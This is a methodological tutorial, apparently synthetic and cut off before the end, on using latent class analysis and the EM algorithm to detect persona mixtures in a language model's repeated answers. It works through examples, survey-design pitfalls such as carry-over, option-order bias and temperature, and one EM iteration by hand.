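# Fitting latent-class and finite-mixture models to language model answers

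## What a mixture model says about a language model's answers

Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding unobserved groups among respondents. The analyst starts with a table of answers to categorical questions and looks for a small number of respondent types, each with its own way of answering, that would produce the patterns in the table. The method fits a kind of finite mixture model, in which each row of data comes from one of K components, with a fixed probability for each component.

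The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld set out the idea of latent classes around 1950 for attitude surveys, and Leo Goodman's 1974 work gave researchers a practical way to estimate them. The same mathematics now appears in work on language models, which often answer the same question differently on different runs because they sample each word from a probability distribution. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) treats a new user as belonging to one of a list of AI personas and connects this structure to Goodman's latent class analysis. Here and below, a persona is a stable way of answering across questions that a model may take on in a conversation. When a model's answers vary, the variation may come from switching between personas or from chance within a single persona.

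### One percentage, three explanations

Suppose a language model answers yes to a yes/no question in 69% of runs, each a fresh conversation with the same prompt. Its response distribution for that question is 0.69 yes and 0.31 no. At least three mechanisms could produce this distribution.

The model might take on persona A in 70% of runs and persona B in the other 30%. If A says yes with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The same rate could also come from a single persona with no settled view, which says yes with probability 0.69 in every run. Or the probability of a yes might vary by degrees from run to run, with values such as 0.5, 0.8 and 0.65, an average of 0.69 and no natural groups.

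No number of runs on this one question can distinguish these three explanations. Each run yields a single yes or no, and the probability of a yes, averaged over whatever varies between runs, is 0.69 under all three. Ten thousand runs would estimate that rate to within about one percentage point, but the three explanations would still fit equally well. Even if we knew there were two personas, we could not determine their weights or yes rates. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with yes rates of 0.98 and 0.40 also give 0.69, as does a mixture in which one persona always says yes and accounts for 69% of the runs while the other always says no.

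Asking each run several questions solves this problem. If a run has taken on persona A, all its answers should show it. The data then form a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. An item is one question in a fixed set, or battery, that every respondent answers. A respondent can be a conversation, a prompted persona or a whole model; in the example below it is a conversation.

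### The latent class formula

The model that connects classes to such a table is

$$P(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} p_{jk}(x_j)$$

Here $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_J)$ is one row, the answers of one respondent to all $J$ items. $K$ is the number of latent classes, called "latent" because the analyst infers membership without observing it. The mixing weight $w_k$ is the share of rows that come from class $k$, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that a member of class $k$ gives the answer $x_j$ to item $j$ is $p_{jk}(x_j)$, and all these probabilities for one class make up its item profile. A yes/no item needs only one probability per class (a Bernoulli probability), while an item with five options needs one for each option.

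For each class, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the observed answers across the items. It then averages these products over the classes because the row's class is unknown.

The multiplication relies on the main assumption, local independence, which means that once you know a respondent's class, its answer to one item gives no further information about its answer to another. For example, if a member of class A says yes to the first question, its probability of saying yes to the second doesn't change. Answers across the whole table can still be strongly correlated, but under the model all of that correlation comes from the mixing of classes. Real batteries can break the assumption, for example when two items are near-paraphrases.

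The number of classes matters just as much. Four yes/no items allow 16 possible rows, and any distribution over those rows is a mixture of 16 classes, each of which always gives one particular row. So saying that a model's answers "are a mixture" rules nothing out without a limit on $K$. A two-class mixture has nine free parameters (one weight and eight yes probabilities) to fit 15 free row probabilities, so the data can contradict it.

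### Four questions, worked through

A mixture model for four yes/no items might have two classes. Class A has weight 0.7 and a 0.9 probability of a yes answer on each item, while class B has weight 0.3 and a 0.2 probability. The marginal yes rate for each item is then 0.69.

If a single persona answered each item independently with a 0.69 chance of yes, four yeses would have probability 0.69⁴ = 0.227. Under the two classes, the probability is 0.7 × 0.9⁴ + 0.3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.460, about twice as high. Four noes have probability 0.009 under the single persona and 0.123 under the two classes, about 13 times as high. Because each class's yes rate is the same on all four items, only the number of yeses matters, so a small table can show the full comparison.

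| Yes answers out of four | Share of rows if answers are independent | Share of rows under classes A and B | Probability that such a row is from class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.227 | 0.460 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.212 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.080 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.123 | under 0.001 |

The correlation between any two items also differs between the coin and the classes. Under the coin it is zero. Under the classes the covariance of two items is $w_A w_B (p_A - p_B)^2$, which is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.1029. The variance of one item is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, so the correlation is 0.48. The covariance is proportional to the squared gap between the profiles, so personas that differ only mildly produce almost no correlation. If the weights stay the same and the yes rates change to 0.75 and 0.55, the overall rate is still 0.69, but the correlation falls to 0.04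 and the probability of four yeses falls to 0.249, only slightly above the coin's 0.227. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence against distinct personas, unless there is reason to expect them to differ a lot.

A correlation of 0.48 rules out the single persona that answers every item independently, but not the graded tendency. If each run has its own yes probability, the same for all four items, drawn from a smooth (beta) distribution with mean 0.69 and the same variance as in the two-class case, the correlation is again exactly 0.48. The probability of four yeses is 0.474, against 0.460 under the two classes. The clearest difference is in the share of rows with two yeses, which is 12% under the beta distribution and 8% under the two classes. Choosing between classes and a latent trait (an unobserved quantity on a continuous scale that governs the answers) depends on differences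 of about this size.

Given the classes, Bayes' rule turns a row into a probability of belonging to each of them, its posterior membership:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{w_k \prod_j p_{jk}(x_j)}{P(x)}$$

For the row yes, yes, yes, no, class A contributes 0.7 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.05103 and class B contributes 0.3 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.00192, so A's share of the total is 0.96. For yes, yes, no, no, the contributions are 0.00567 and 0.00768, so A's share is 0.42.

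An even split points to B, even though B is the rarer class, because a no from this model is more informative than a yes. The odds start at 7 to 3 in favour of A. Each yes multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each no divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. Two yeses and two noes leave the odds at 0.74 to 1.

A posterior of 0.42 is the probability that the row came from class A. It does not mean the respondent is 42% A, because in the formula every row comes wholly from one class. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* makes the same distinction for its own model, where the prior gives a hard assignment and the posterior is soft. Assigning each row of the example to its likelier class puts about 4.5% of rows in the wrong one. That figure assumes that the weights and profiles are known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them from the same table.

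The example also leaves open what class A represents. A respondent that says yes to nearly everything may hold opinions that happen to line up with the wording, or it may just tend to agree. Tending to agree is a response style, a tendency tied to the answer format regardless of content, and a class in the formula can just as easily represent a response style as a persona.

### Why anyone expects personas in a language model

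A language model is trained to predict the next word in documents by a huge number of authors, who disagree with one another, but each document is mostly consistent with itself. To predict well, the model has to infer what sort of author wrote the document.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy version of this with known author types and weights. He imagined an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author: A-types, who believe one set of propositions, B-types, who believe another, and O-types, who believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each from this mixture model and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Of the documents the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and 36% only with an O-type, close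 to the true weights of one third each. A linear classifier recovered the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type documents, 89% of its output was A-type.

This is the cleanest case because Andreas put the classes into the training data. It shows that next-word training can carry a mixture in the data over to the model's output. It doesn't show whether real text contains anything like three sharply distinct types, and Andreas notes that real models do not infer authors so neatly.

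He also points out that the network does not commit to an author before it begins to write. Information about the author enters bit by bit, as each token is sampled. The latent class formula still applies, even though it seems to give a row its class first and its answers afterwards. In the four-question example, the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that the first answer is yes. The probability of another yes is 0.839 after one yes, 0.885 after two and 0.897 after three. The product of these four numbers is 0.460, the same probability of four yeses as before. A model that chose A or B at the start would therefore produce the same distribution of answers as one that only shifted its odds after reading its own earlier answers. A good fit is evidence about the pattern of answers, but it cannot show when, or whether, anything inside the model made a choice. It also follows that the answers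 have to come from one conversation. If only the conversation holds the persona in place, asking the questions in four separate conversations would return the probability of four yeses to 0.227.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, make the same point with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a dialogue agent to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes/no questions. They argue that the agent does not settle on an object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They therefore describe a dialogue agent as a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a probability distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They add that an agent with a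 hidden scratchpad could write its object down and stick to it. Their argument concerns base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, and is based on how sampling works rather than on counted trials.

In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) express a language model's output distribution as a weighted mixture of persona distributions, with an integral rather than a sum over personas, and let the prompt change the weights by Bayes' rule. They tested the method on yes/no statements belonging to 99 personas. Llama-2-7b-chat answered as the target persona would 65.5% of the time when asked directly, 79.7% with three randomly chosen example statements before the question, and 88.1% with three well-chosen ones. We would expect these results if the examples shifted weight towards a persona, but a model that only picked up the pattern of the examples would improve too. Choi and Li assume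 the mixture form, and any output distribution would fit it if the number of personas were unlimited.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, call pretrained models "Persona Mixture Models". The hidden variable is the speaker's state, including emotions, beliefs and goals, and the context makes some speakers more likely than others. On this view, two runs from the same thin description ought to differ, because the description fits many people and each run picks out a different subset of them. They tested pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Real human replies were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own output. For the tuned versions, their own output was very predictable and the human replies were much less so. This supports the claim that base models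 cover the range of human speakers, but it is little evidence about whether that range falls into classes.

Personas may be harder to find in commercial assistants, which have all been trained further after pretraining. Kang and colleagues hold that this further training largely cuts the link between context and personality and leaves a single voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, instead proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The formal version starts with a distribution over personas and treats each training example as evidence, giving more weight to hypotheses about the Assistant that predict the trained response and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant that appears in a given run can vary with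 chance and context. The paper explicitly does not claim that a single persona is consistent across contexts.

The two accounts therefore predict different results for the 69% model. If tuning leaves one voice, most of the split should be chance within that voice and the items should be nearly uncorrelated, whereas if it leaves a spread of Assistants, some correlation should remain. Marks and colleagues base their case on how models generalise from fine-tuning, on their behaviour, and on interpretability work, so a battery of questions answered over many runs would be a separate test. In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user the sum was incorrect, and then reversed itself. They trace this to a strong bias towards answering no to yes/no questions about simple arithmetic, and a battery of such questions could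 produce a "sceptical" class that reflects only that bias.

There is some evidence that the Assistant persona outweighs all others. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, used system prompts to give Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 22 different roles, had each role write one-sentence summaries of news articles, and then asked the model, with no role assigned, whether it had written them. The model said it had written 89% of the librarian's summaries and 5% of the pirate's. Across all pairs of roles, the claims fell into two blocks, one of roles close to the Assistant (librarian, professor, academic) and one of distinctive roles such as pirate, dragon and Shakespeare. These blocks resemble latent classes, but the roles came from the system prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how much weight the pirate has without such a prompt. That weight is presumably very small.

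Personas need not form discrete classes. *R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) starts from the persona selection model and treats the persona as a continuous state. The task and the prompt select this state, which then organises everything the model writes. The state is an assumption that the paper does not test. If it is right, persona differences are real and correlate the answers across a battery, but the runs need not fall into separate groups that a latent class model could find.

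## Collecting answers so that classes can show

A latent class is a group of rows, so its meaning depends on what each row represents. If each row is a conversation, a class is a group of conversations that share a way of answering. If each row is a whole language model, a class is a group of models that answer alike, and finding one gives no evidence about whether any single model switches between personas. The analyst chooses what a row represents before fitting anything, and later steps can't correct a bad choice.

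| What supplies a row | What can make the answers in a row go together | What a class would be |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation that answers the whole battery | A lasting persona, a response style, or the influence of earlier answers | A way of answering that some conversations share |
| Separate calls, one per item, joined afterwards | Nothing | There is only one class |
| One prompted persona | The persona description | A group of descriptions that the model treats alike |
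| One language model | Shared training data and tuning methods | A family of similar models |

*Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (2025) uses whole models as respondents, which shows how models differ from one another but not why one model's answers vary.

Running time often decides whether questions are asked in one conversation or in separate calls. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, put a 16-question survey to 7,530 simulated respondents, three times each. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, this took about nine and a half hours when the questions followed one another in one chat, under three and a half hours with a fresh context for each question, and about an hour and a half with all the questions in one prompt. The single prompt also matched real survey answers within demographic groups about 8% better than fresh contexts did, and they recommend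 it as the default. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) notes, in favour of separate calls, that a model with a short context window may lose part of a long prompt and that it may attend less to each item. Separate calls fail completely to capture how answers within a row go together, which neither argument addresses.

### Why separate calls can only give one class

Suppose a model really does take on persona $k$ with probability $w_k$ at the start of every call, and the analyst asks each item in a call of its own. The call for item 1 draws a persona, the call for item 2 draws again, and neither draw affects the other. The probability of the answer $x_j$ in its call is

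$$m_j(x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, p_{jk}(x_j)$$

The calls are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and a row joined from $J$ calls has probability

$$P(x) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} m_j(x_j) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, p_{jk}(x_j)$$

Here the sum is inside the product, not outside it as in the latent class formula, so the model has a single class with item profile $m_j$. Every call had a persona, but the joined table doesn't show which answers came from the same persona.

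In the four-question example, every $m_j$ gives yes a probability of 0.69, so the joined table is what a single persona would produce by answering each item independently. The probability of four yeses falls from 0.460 to 0.227, and the correlation between items falls from 0.48 to zero. Collecting more rows only makes the estimate of that zero correlation more precise. A two-class model will still fit any finite table of this kind slightly better than a one-class model, because its extra parameters can follow chance patterns. An analyst who looked only at raw fit could therefore report two personas from data that cannot distinguish two personas from one.

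The proof assumes that the calls in a row share nothing that differs between rows. If the analyst collects half the rows before a model update and half after, or changes the instructions partway through, the rows will differ systematically, and classes can appear that correspond to model versions or instructions.

### Prompted personas put the classes in by hand

A persona description is one thing that separate calls can share. If every call for a row begins with the same description, the answers in that row are correlated to the extent that the description determines them, and they are independent given the description. A latent class model can then find groups among the descriptions. Those groups show how the model responds to an assigned role, not which roles it takes on without one.

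Prompted personas also tend to fall into groups that are too sharply divided. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared prompted personas with human respondents across three model families and three US surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among the personas as among people, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the personas' answers as in people's.

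*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly a description fixes a model's answers, using data from December 2025. The study gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, the role of an adult with strong, moderate or almost no symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder). Each role came in three wordings with the same content, and a fourth condition gave no role. Each combination ran in 50 independent conversations, which left 3,473 in total after some failures. In each conversation, the model wrote a first-person account of a workday and filled in a clinical self-report scale, which gave a 12-item score from 0 to 36. Three language models that did not see the role instructions also rated the accounts.

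A mixed-effects model then split the variance of the scores into an effect of the assigned persona, an offset for each language model, an offset for each wording and a remainder. In the self-reports, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance, the language model for 0.3%, the wording for 0.5% and the remainder for 6.8%. In the ratings of the accounts, the persona accounted for 89.5% and the remainder for 7.2%.

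Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret the remainder as fluctuation between conversations under identical conditions. It probably overestimates that fluctuation, because the mixed-effects model only adds effects together. The moderate persona scored 15.1 when the prompt gave symptom levels as numbers and 21.1 when it described them in prose, while the strong persona scored slightly higher with numbers (30.1 against 28.2). Added effects can't represent that reversal, so it ends up in the remainder.

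The 92% also depends on how far apart the researchers set the personas. Their average self-reports were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0, which covers most of the scale. The moderate role averaged 18.5 (SD 4.0), and no role averaged 14.7 (SD 4.5). If the researchers had compared only these two conditions, the role would have explained about 17% of the variance, by a rough calculation.

The no-role condition is the relevant one for a model without a prompted persona, and its results differ greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 13 and 20, with a standard deviation of 0.9. DeepSeek V3.2 scored between 0 and 17, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 17 would have a standard deviation of 5.2, so DeepSeek's scores lay more towards the two ends. Perhaps it answered as a machine with no symptoms in some conversations and as an ordinary distracted adult in others. Total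 scores are a poor test of this, because one very variable way of answering could also produce a wide spread. The 12 separate answers from each of those 50 conversations would be a better test, because they form the kind of table that latent class analysis takes.

In a second experiment, the conversations lasted 18 turns, and the models filled in the scale at turns 6, 12 and 18. The persona accounted for 90.8% of the variance in self-reports, stable differences between conversations for 5.5%, and the remainder for 2.6%. So most of the variance that the persona didn't explain came from differences that stayed fairly constant within a conversation. Part of the 5.5% will again be differences in how each model plays each role. Another part may come from models copying their earlier answers, if they could see them.

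### What earlier answers do to later ones

Copying of this kind is the main drawback of asking the whole battery in one conversation. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for personality tests of language models, models each answer as a function of the current question and all earlier questions and answers. In the latent class formula, earlier answers are only evidence of the row's class, but in a real conversation they can also affect later answers directly.

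Question order affects people too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Pilsung Kang, 2026) opens with a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when they were asked about him first, and 57% did when they were asked about Al Gore first. Gore's rating was 68% when he came first and 60% after Clinton. Language models may be more sensitive. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing. Swapping the order of the questions about near and far housing shifted θ, one of the study's estimates of how much proximity matters, by 0.10 to 0.37 in four open models. The overall proximity effect moved by as much as 0.90. In people, θ shifted by 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero, though the study did not directly test the difference between models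 and people.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how one earlier answer affects a later one in 22 open-weight models. He wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, giving 3,600 ordered pairs of questions on the same subject. For each pair, he inserted either a yes or a no as the model's own answer to the first question, kept everything else the same, and measured the change in the log-odds of a yes to the second. The average change in the probability of a yes was between 0.06 and 0.22 in 21 of the models and 0.71 in the smallest Qwen3 model.

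A mixture also predicts a shift like this, so it isn't necessarily a flaw in the data. In the four-question example, the probability of a second yes is 0.839 after a yes and 0.358 after a no, a difference of 2.2 in log-odds. But some of Armstrong's results are hard to explain by personas with opinions. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a yes made the next yes more likely in every pair, whatever the two questions were about. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a yes had this effect in 12% of pairs when the system prompt described a survey respondent and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. Both are open models of modest size, and Armstrong supplied the first answers instead of using the models' own, so the effect could be different in ordinary conversations.

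Carry-over between items can produce answers much like those from a mixture of classes. Suppose a single persona says yes with probability 0.69, and on every item after the first it repeats its previous answer with probability 0.48 and otherwise answers afresh. Kang analyses this repetition rule for pairs of questions. Neighbouring items then have a correlation of 0.48, the same as under classes A and B. The probability of four yeses is 0.407, which is much closer to the 0.460 under the two classes than to the 0.227 for a persona that answers each item independently.

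### Keeping the persona without the carry-over

The usual precaution against carry-over is to randomise the order of the items in each conversation. In the repetition example with a fixed order, the correlation falls from 0.48 between neighbouring items to 0.11 between the first and last. With random orders, it averages about 0.34 for every pair. The carry-over remains, and spreading it evenly makes it look more like a class. Random order therefore helps only if the analyst records the position of every answer and can use it to test for carry-over.

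Branching prevents one item from influencing another. The analyst lets a conversation run for a while, copies it, and asks each item in its own copy, so the answers share only the common opening, or prefix. The joined row keeps the persona's correlations if the prefix has settled the persona, but if the prefix has settled nothing, the copies are equivalent to separate calls and the product argument applies again.

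Most cases will fall between these, and the four-question example shows how much the method can lose. If a model only shifts its odds between A and B as it reads its own answers, the probability of four yeses is 0.227 with an empty prefix. It rises to 0.408 with the first item in the prefix and the other three in branches, and to 0.454 with two items in the prefix, close to the 0.460 of an unbroken conversation. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a dialogue agent playing 20 questions need not have settled on an object before it names one, which gives some reason to expect this kind of loss. A free-text prefix, such as the workday accounts in *Stable Personas*, would avoid using up items.

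Branching also lets the analyst ask the same item several times from one prefix, which shows how much the answers vary by chance once the prefix is fixed. All the branches from one prefix still count as a single respondent. Branching takes only modest compute where software can store and reuse the computation for the shared prefix, as the framework by Kreutner and colleagues does.

The labels and order of answer options can bias a model's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, to 43 models and found that all of them leaned towards or away from the option labelled A. Kreutner and colleagues report a bias towards the last option. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first.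 One precaution is counterbalancing, which means showing the options in each order equally often.

The analyst should randomise the option order separately for every item in every row. A model with no personas might answer yes with probability 0.94 when yes is option A and 0.44 when it is option B. If one coin flip sets the order for a whole row, half the rows will have a yes rate of 0.94 and half a rate of 0.44. The layout alone then produces a perfect two-class mixture, with a correlation of 0.29 between items. With a separate flip for each item, the correlation disappears.

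Keying means wording some items so that yes expresses an opinion and others so that no expresses it. A respondent that holds the opinion will switch between yes and no, while one that agrees with everything will say yes throughout. Swapping labels gives a similar check. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether adding "right?" to a question changes a model's answer. It repeated the test on 102 models with the letters A and B in place of yes and no, and counterbalanced what each letter meant. Of the 49 models that had clearly become less likely to agree when "right?" was added, 48 also became less likely to agree in the repeated test. The largest increases in agreement shrank, from 32 points to 4 in one model and from 24 to 6 in another, which suggests that much of each increase came from a habit of saying yes.

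### Sampling answers or reading probabilities

An analyst can sample answers and count them, or read the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. Early survey work read the probabilities. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, following a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, show the question with lettered options, take the probabilities of the option letters as the next token, and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives the response distribution for one question without sampling noise. But because each question is asked separately, a full set of these distributions contains only the margins $m_j$, and by the product argument no class can appear in them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers were close to uniform after averaging over option orders. That could come from a model with no view, or from an even split between two personas that always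 disagree.

They also sampled whole questionnaires, summarizing the previous answers in the prompt for each new question. This gave 100,000 rows of 25 items for most of the models and 500 rows for GPT-4. They found that a classifier could tell these rows from census records with more than 90% accuracy. A table of this form would also suit a latent class analysis.

For a short battery, token probabilities can give the joint distribution exactly. The probability of a row of answers is the product of each answer's probability given the answers before it. For four yes/no items, the analyst inserts every possible history of answers and reads the probability of the next answer, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 readings and gives all 16 row probabilities. These have no sampling error, so any misfit of a two-class model is real. All 24 orders of the items take at most 360 readings. The method soon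 becomes impractical, since ten yes/no items need 1,023 readings for one order, and eight items with five options each need 97,656.

Reading answer probabilities directly also requires a provider that exposes them. The interface that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used for OpenAI's models returned only the top five. Reading the probabilities is harder still with a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of the answer depends on the reasoning the model sampled, and each measurement covers only one of many possible lines of reasoning.

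Kang used this branching on inserted answers to reconstruct the joint distribution of pairs of judgments in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The probabilities were close to 0 or 1 in 17 of 18 item pairs when the model judged directly and in 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Answers that vary this little leave nothing for classes to explain, and he recommends checking for this before interpreting any structure. The problem seems common. In the 19 instruction-tuned models that Armstrong tested, about two thirds of the second questions had an answer with a probability of at least 0.99 when he asked them alone. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) ran each prompted persona 50 times, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced the same score every time. A small pilot can show which items vary at all.

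Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling, changes both the classes and the amount of variation. For a yes/no answer, a temperature of $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so 0.5 squares them. A temperature of 0 always picks the likelier answer, so every row is the same. The effect builds up over a conversation. If a model's token probabilities follow the four-question example, 58% of rows are all yes or all no at a temperature of 1, and 89% are at 0.5. An analyst working at 0.5 would find two much purer personas than the model has at 1. Bang and colleagues found that raising the temperature weakened the excessive correlations between opinions only by making answers more random. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so it is the natural choice for an analyst who wants to describe them.

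### Refusals, and how much to collect

A model may decline to answer, and dropping those rows can distort the mixing weights. Suppose class B in the four-question example refuses each item with probability 0.2 and class A never refuses. Only 0.8⁴ = 41% of B's rows are then complete, so discarding every row with a refusal makes B's weight appear to be 0.15 instead of 0.30. Counting a refusal as a third possible answer is safer and lets the classes differ in how often they refuse. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left refusals out of their analysis of opinion polls, which suited a comparison with human opinions but would hide a class that mainly refuses. Replies that the software cannot parse are better kept separate, since they may reflect formatting errors rather than reluctance.

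The number of parameters sets a minimum number of items. A model with two classes and $J$ yes/no items has $2J + 1$ parameters, and the table has $2^J - 1$ free probabilities. With three items both numbers are 7, which leaves no spare probabilities for testing the fit. The model still cannot produce three items that are all negatively correlated with one another, but it reproduces many three-item tables exactly whether or not classes exist. Four items leave six spare probabilities. More items also make it easier to assign each row to the right class. With the profiles of classes A and B, going from four items to eight cuts the share of misassigned rows from 4.5% to 0.7%.

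The number of rows needed depends on how different and how rare the personas are. A correlation estimated from $N$ independent rows has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$. The correlation of 0.48 in the example could be distinguished from zero with a few dozen conversations. The milder pair of personas produces a correlation of 0.04, and detecting it at two standard errors from a single pair of items would take about 2,600 conversations. Detecting rare personas also takes a large sample, because a persona that appears in 2% of conversations will be missing from a sample of 50 more than a third of the time.

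Each conversation counts once towards $N$, so 100 conversations with 25 items each give 100 rows, not 2,500. These figures are minimums for detecting that classes exist, and estimating their profiles takes more rows. Before collecting the real data, an analyst can simulate tables in which the personas differ by the smallest amount that would matter, fit the model to them, and see how many rows it takes to recover the classes.

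## Estimating the classes

The analyst looks for the mixing weights and item profiles that make the table of answers most probable. The usual measure is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of $\log P(x)$ over all rows, with $P(x)$ given by the latent class formula. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

Maximising the likelihood directly is awkward because nobody observed which class each row came from. If the analyst knew the classes, the estimates would be simple proportions. Class A's weight would be the share of rows in A, and its yes probability on item 1 would be the share of A's rows with a yes on item 1. If the analyst knew the weights and profiles instead, Bayes' rule would give each row's posterior probability of belonging to each class. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations.

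### The EM algorithm

For $N$ rows, $J$ items and $K$ classes, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Choose starting values for the weights $w_k$ and the profiles $p_{jk}$, usually at random.
2. Use Bayes' rule with the current weights and profiles to compute the posterior membership $r_{ik}$ of every row $i$ in every class $k$ (the expectation step).

3. Recompute the weights and profiles as proportions, counting row $i$ as a fraction $r_{ik}$ of a row in class $k$ (the maximisation step):

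$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_{ik}, \qquad p_{jk}(c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, x_{ij}=c} r_{ik}}{\sum_i r_{ik}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising by more than a small tolerance.

No round can lower the log-likelihood. For a yes/no item, $c$ takes two values, so one probability is enough. For an item with five options, or a yes/no item with refusal as a third answer, the same formula gives one proportion per option.

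Each multiple-choice item should stay a single item. In *Latent Dirichlet Analysis of Categorical Survey Responses*, Munro and Ng (2020) point out that splitting a multiple-choice answer into several yes/no columns creates spurious negative correlations, because a respondent who picks one option cannot pick another. In a latent class fit, that would break local independence within every class. Their model for human survey answers uses multinomial components and lets the weights differ between known groups of respondents, while the profiles stay the same across groups. An analyst with conversations from several system prompts could do the same, treating each prompt as a group.

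### One iteration by hand

Suppose a model answers the four questions from the example in each of 100 conversations. All four answers are yes in 48 conversations and no in 14. Each of the four patterns with three yeses occurs 5 times, each of the six patterns with two yeses occurs once, and each of the four patterns with one yes occurs 3 times. The overall yes rate for each question is 0.69.

The analyst doesn't know the true classes and starts by guessing two equally common ones, A with a yes probability of 0.6 on every item and B with 0.4. Each yes then multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. A row of four yeses has odds of 1.5⁴ = 5.06 to 1 in favor of A, a posterior probability of 0.835.

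| Yes answers | Conversations | Posterior for A | Credited to A | Credited to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 0.835 | 40.1 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.692 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.500 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.308 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.165 | 2.3 | 11.7 |
| Total | 100 | | 62.9 | 37.1 |

The new weight of A is 62.9/100 = 0.63. Its new yes rate on item 1 is the number of rows credited to A with a yes on that item, divided by 62.9. Those rows include all of A's credited rows with four yeses, three quarters of those with three, half of those with two and a quarter of those with one. They total 40.1 + 10.4 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 52.9, so the rate is 52.9/62.9 = 0.84. The same calculation for B gives 16.1/37.1 = 0.43. The other three items have the same rates because all items are alike in the table.

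One iteration moves the yes rates from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.84 and 0.43, and raises the log-likelihood from −264.4 to −212.5. A single class with a yes rate of 0.69 has a log-likelihood of −247.6, so the starting guess fit worse than one class and the first update fits much better. The second iteration gives a weight of 0.65 and yes rates of 0.91 and 0.28. The algorithm settles at a weight of 0.70 and yes rates of 0.91 and 0.17, with a log-likelihood of −192.4. The table came from classes with a weight of 0.7 and yes rates of 0.9 and 0.2, so these estimates are about as close as 100 rows allow.

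Convergence is slow near the end. After five iterations the log-likelihood is within 0.1 of its maximum, but B's yes rate still has to fall from 0.185 to 0.168. A loose stopping rule would therefore give the wrong profile for the rarer class. The *poLCA manual example* sets a tolerance of one ten-millionth and allows up to 3,000 iterations. It uses a package for the statistical language R that Linzer and Lewis, in *poLCA*, describe as combining EM with Newton-Raphson, a method that uses the curvature of the log-likelihood to take better steps.

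The calculation uses only the number of rows with each pattern, so an iteration takes no more computation for a million rows than for a hundred if they show the same patterns.

### Local maxima

The result depends on the starting values. If both classes start with the same profile, every row has the same posterior, both profiles move straight to the overall yes rates, and the algorithm stops at the one-class fit of −247.6. Random starts avoid this problem, but they can end on a local maximum, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere.

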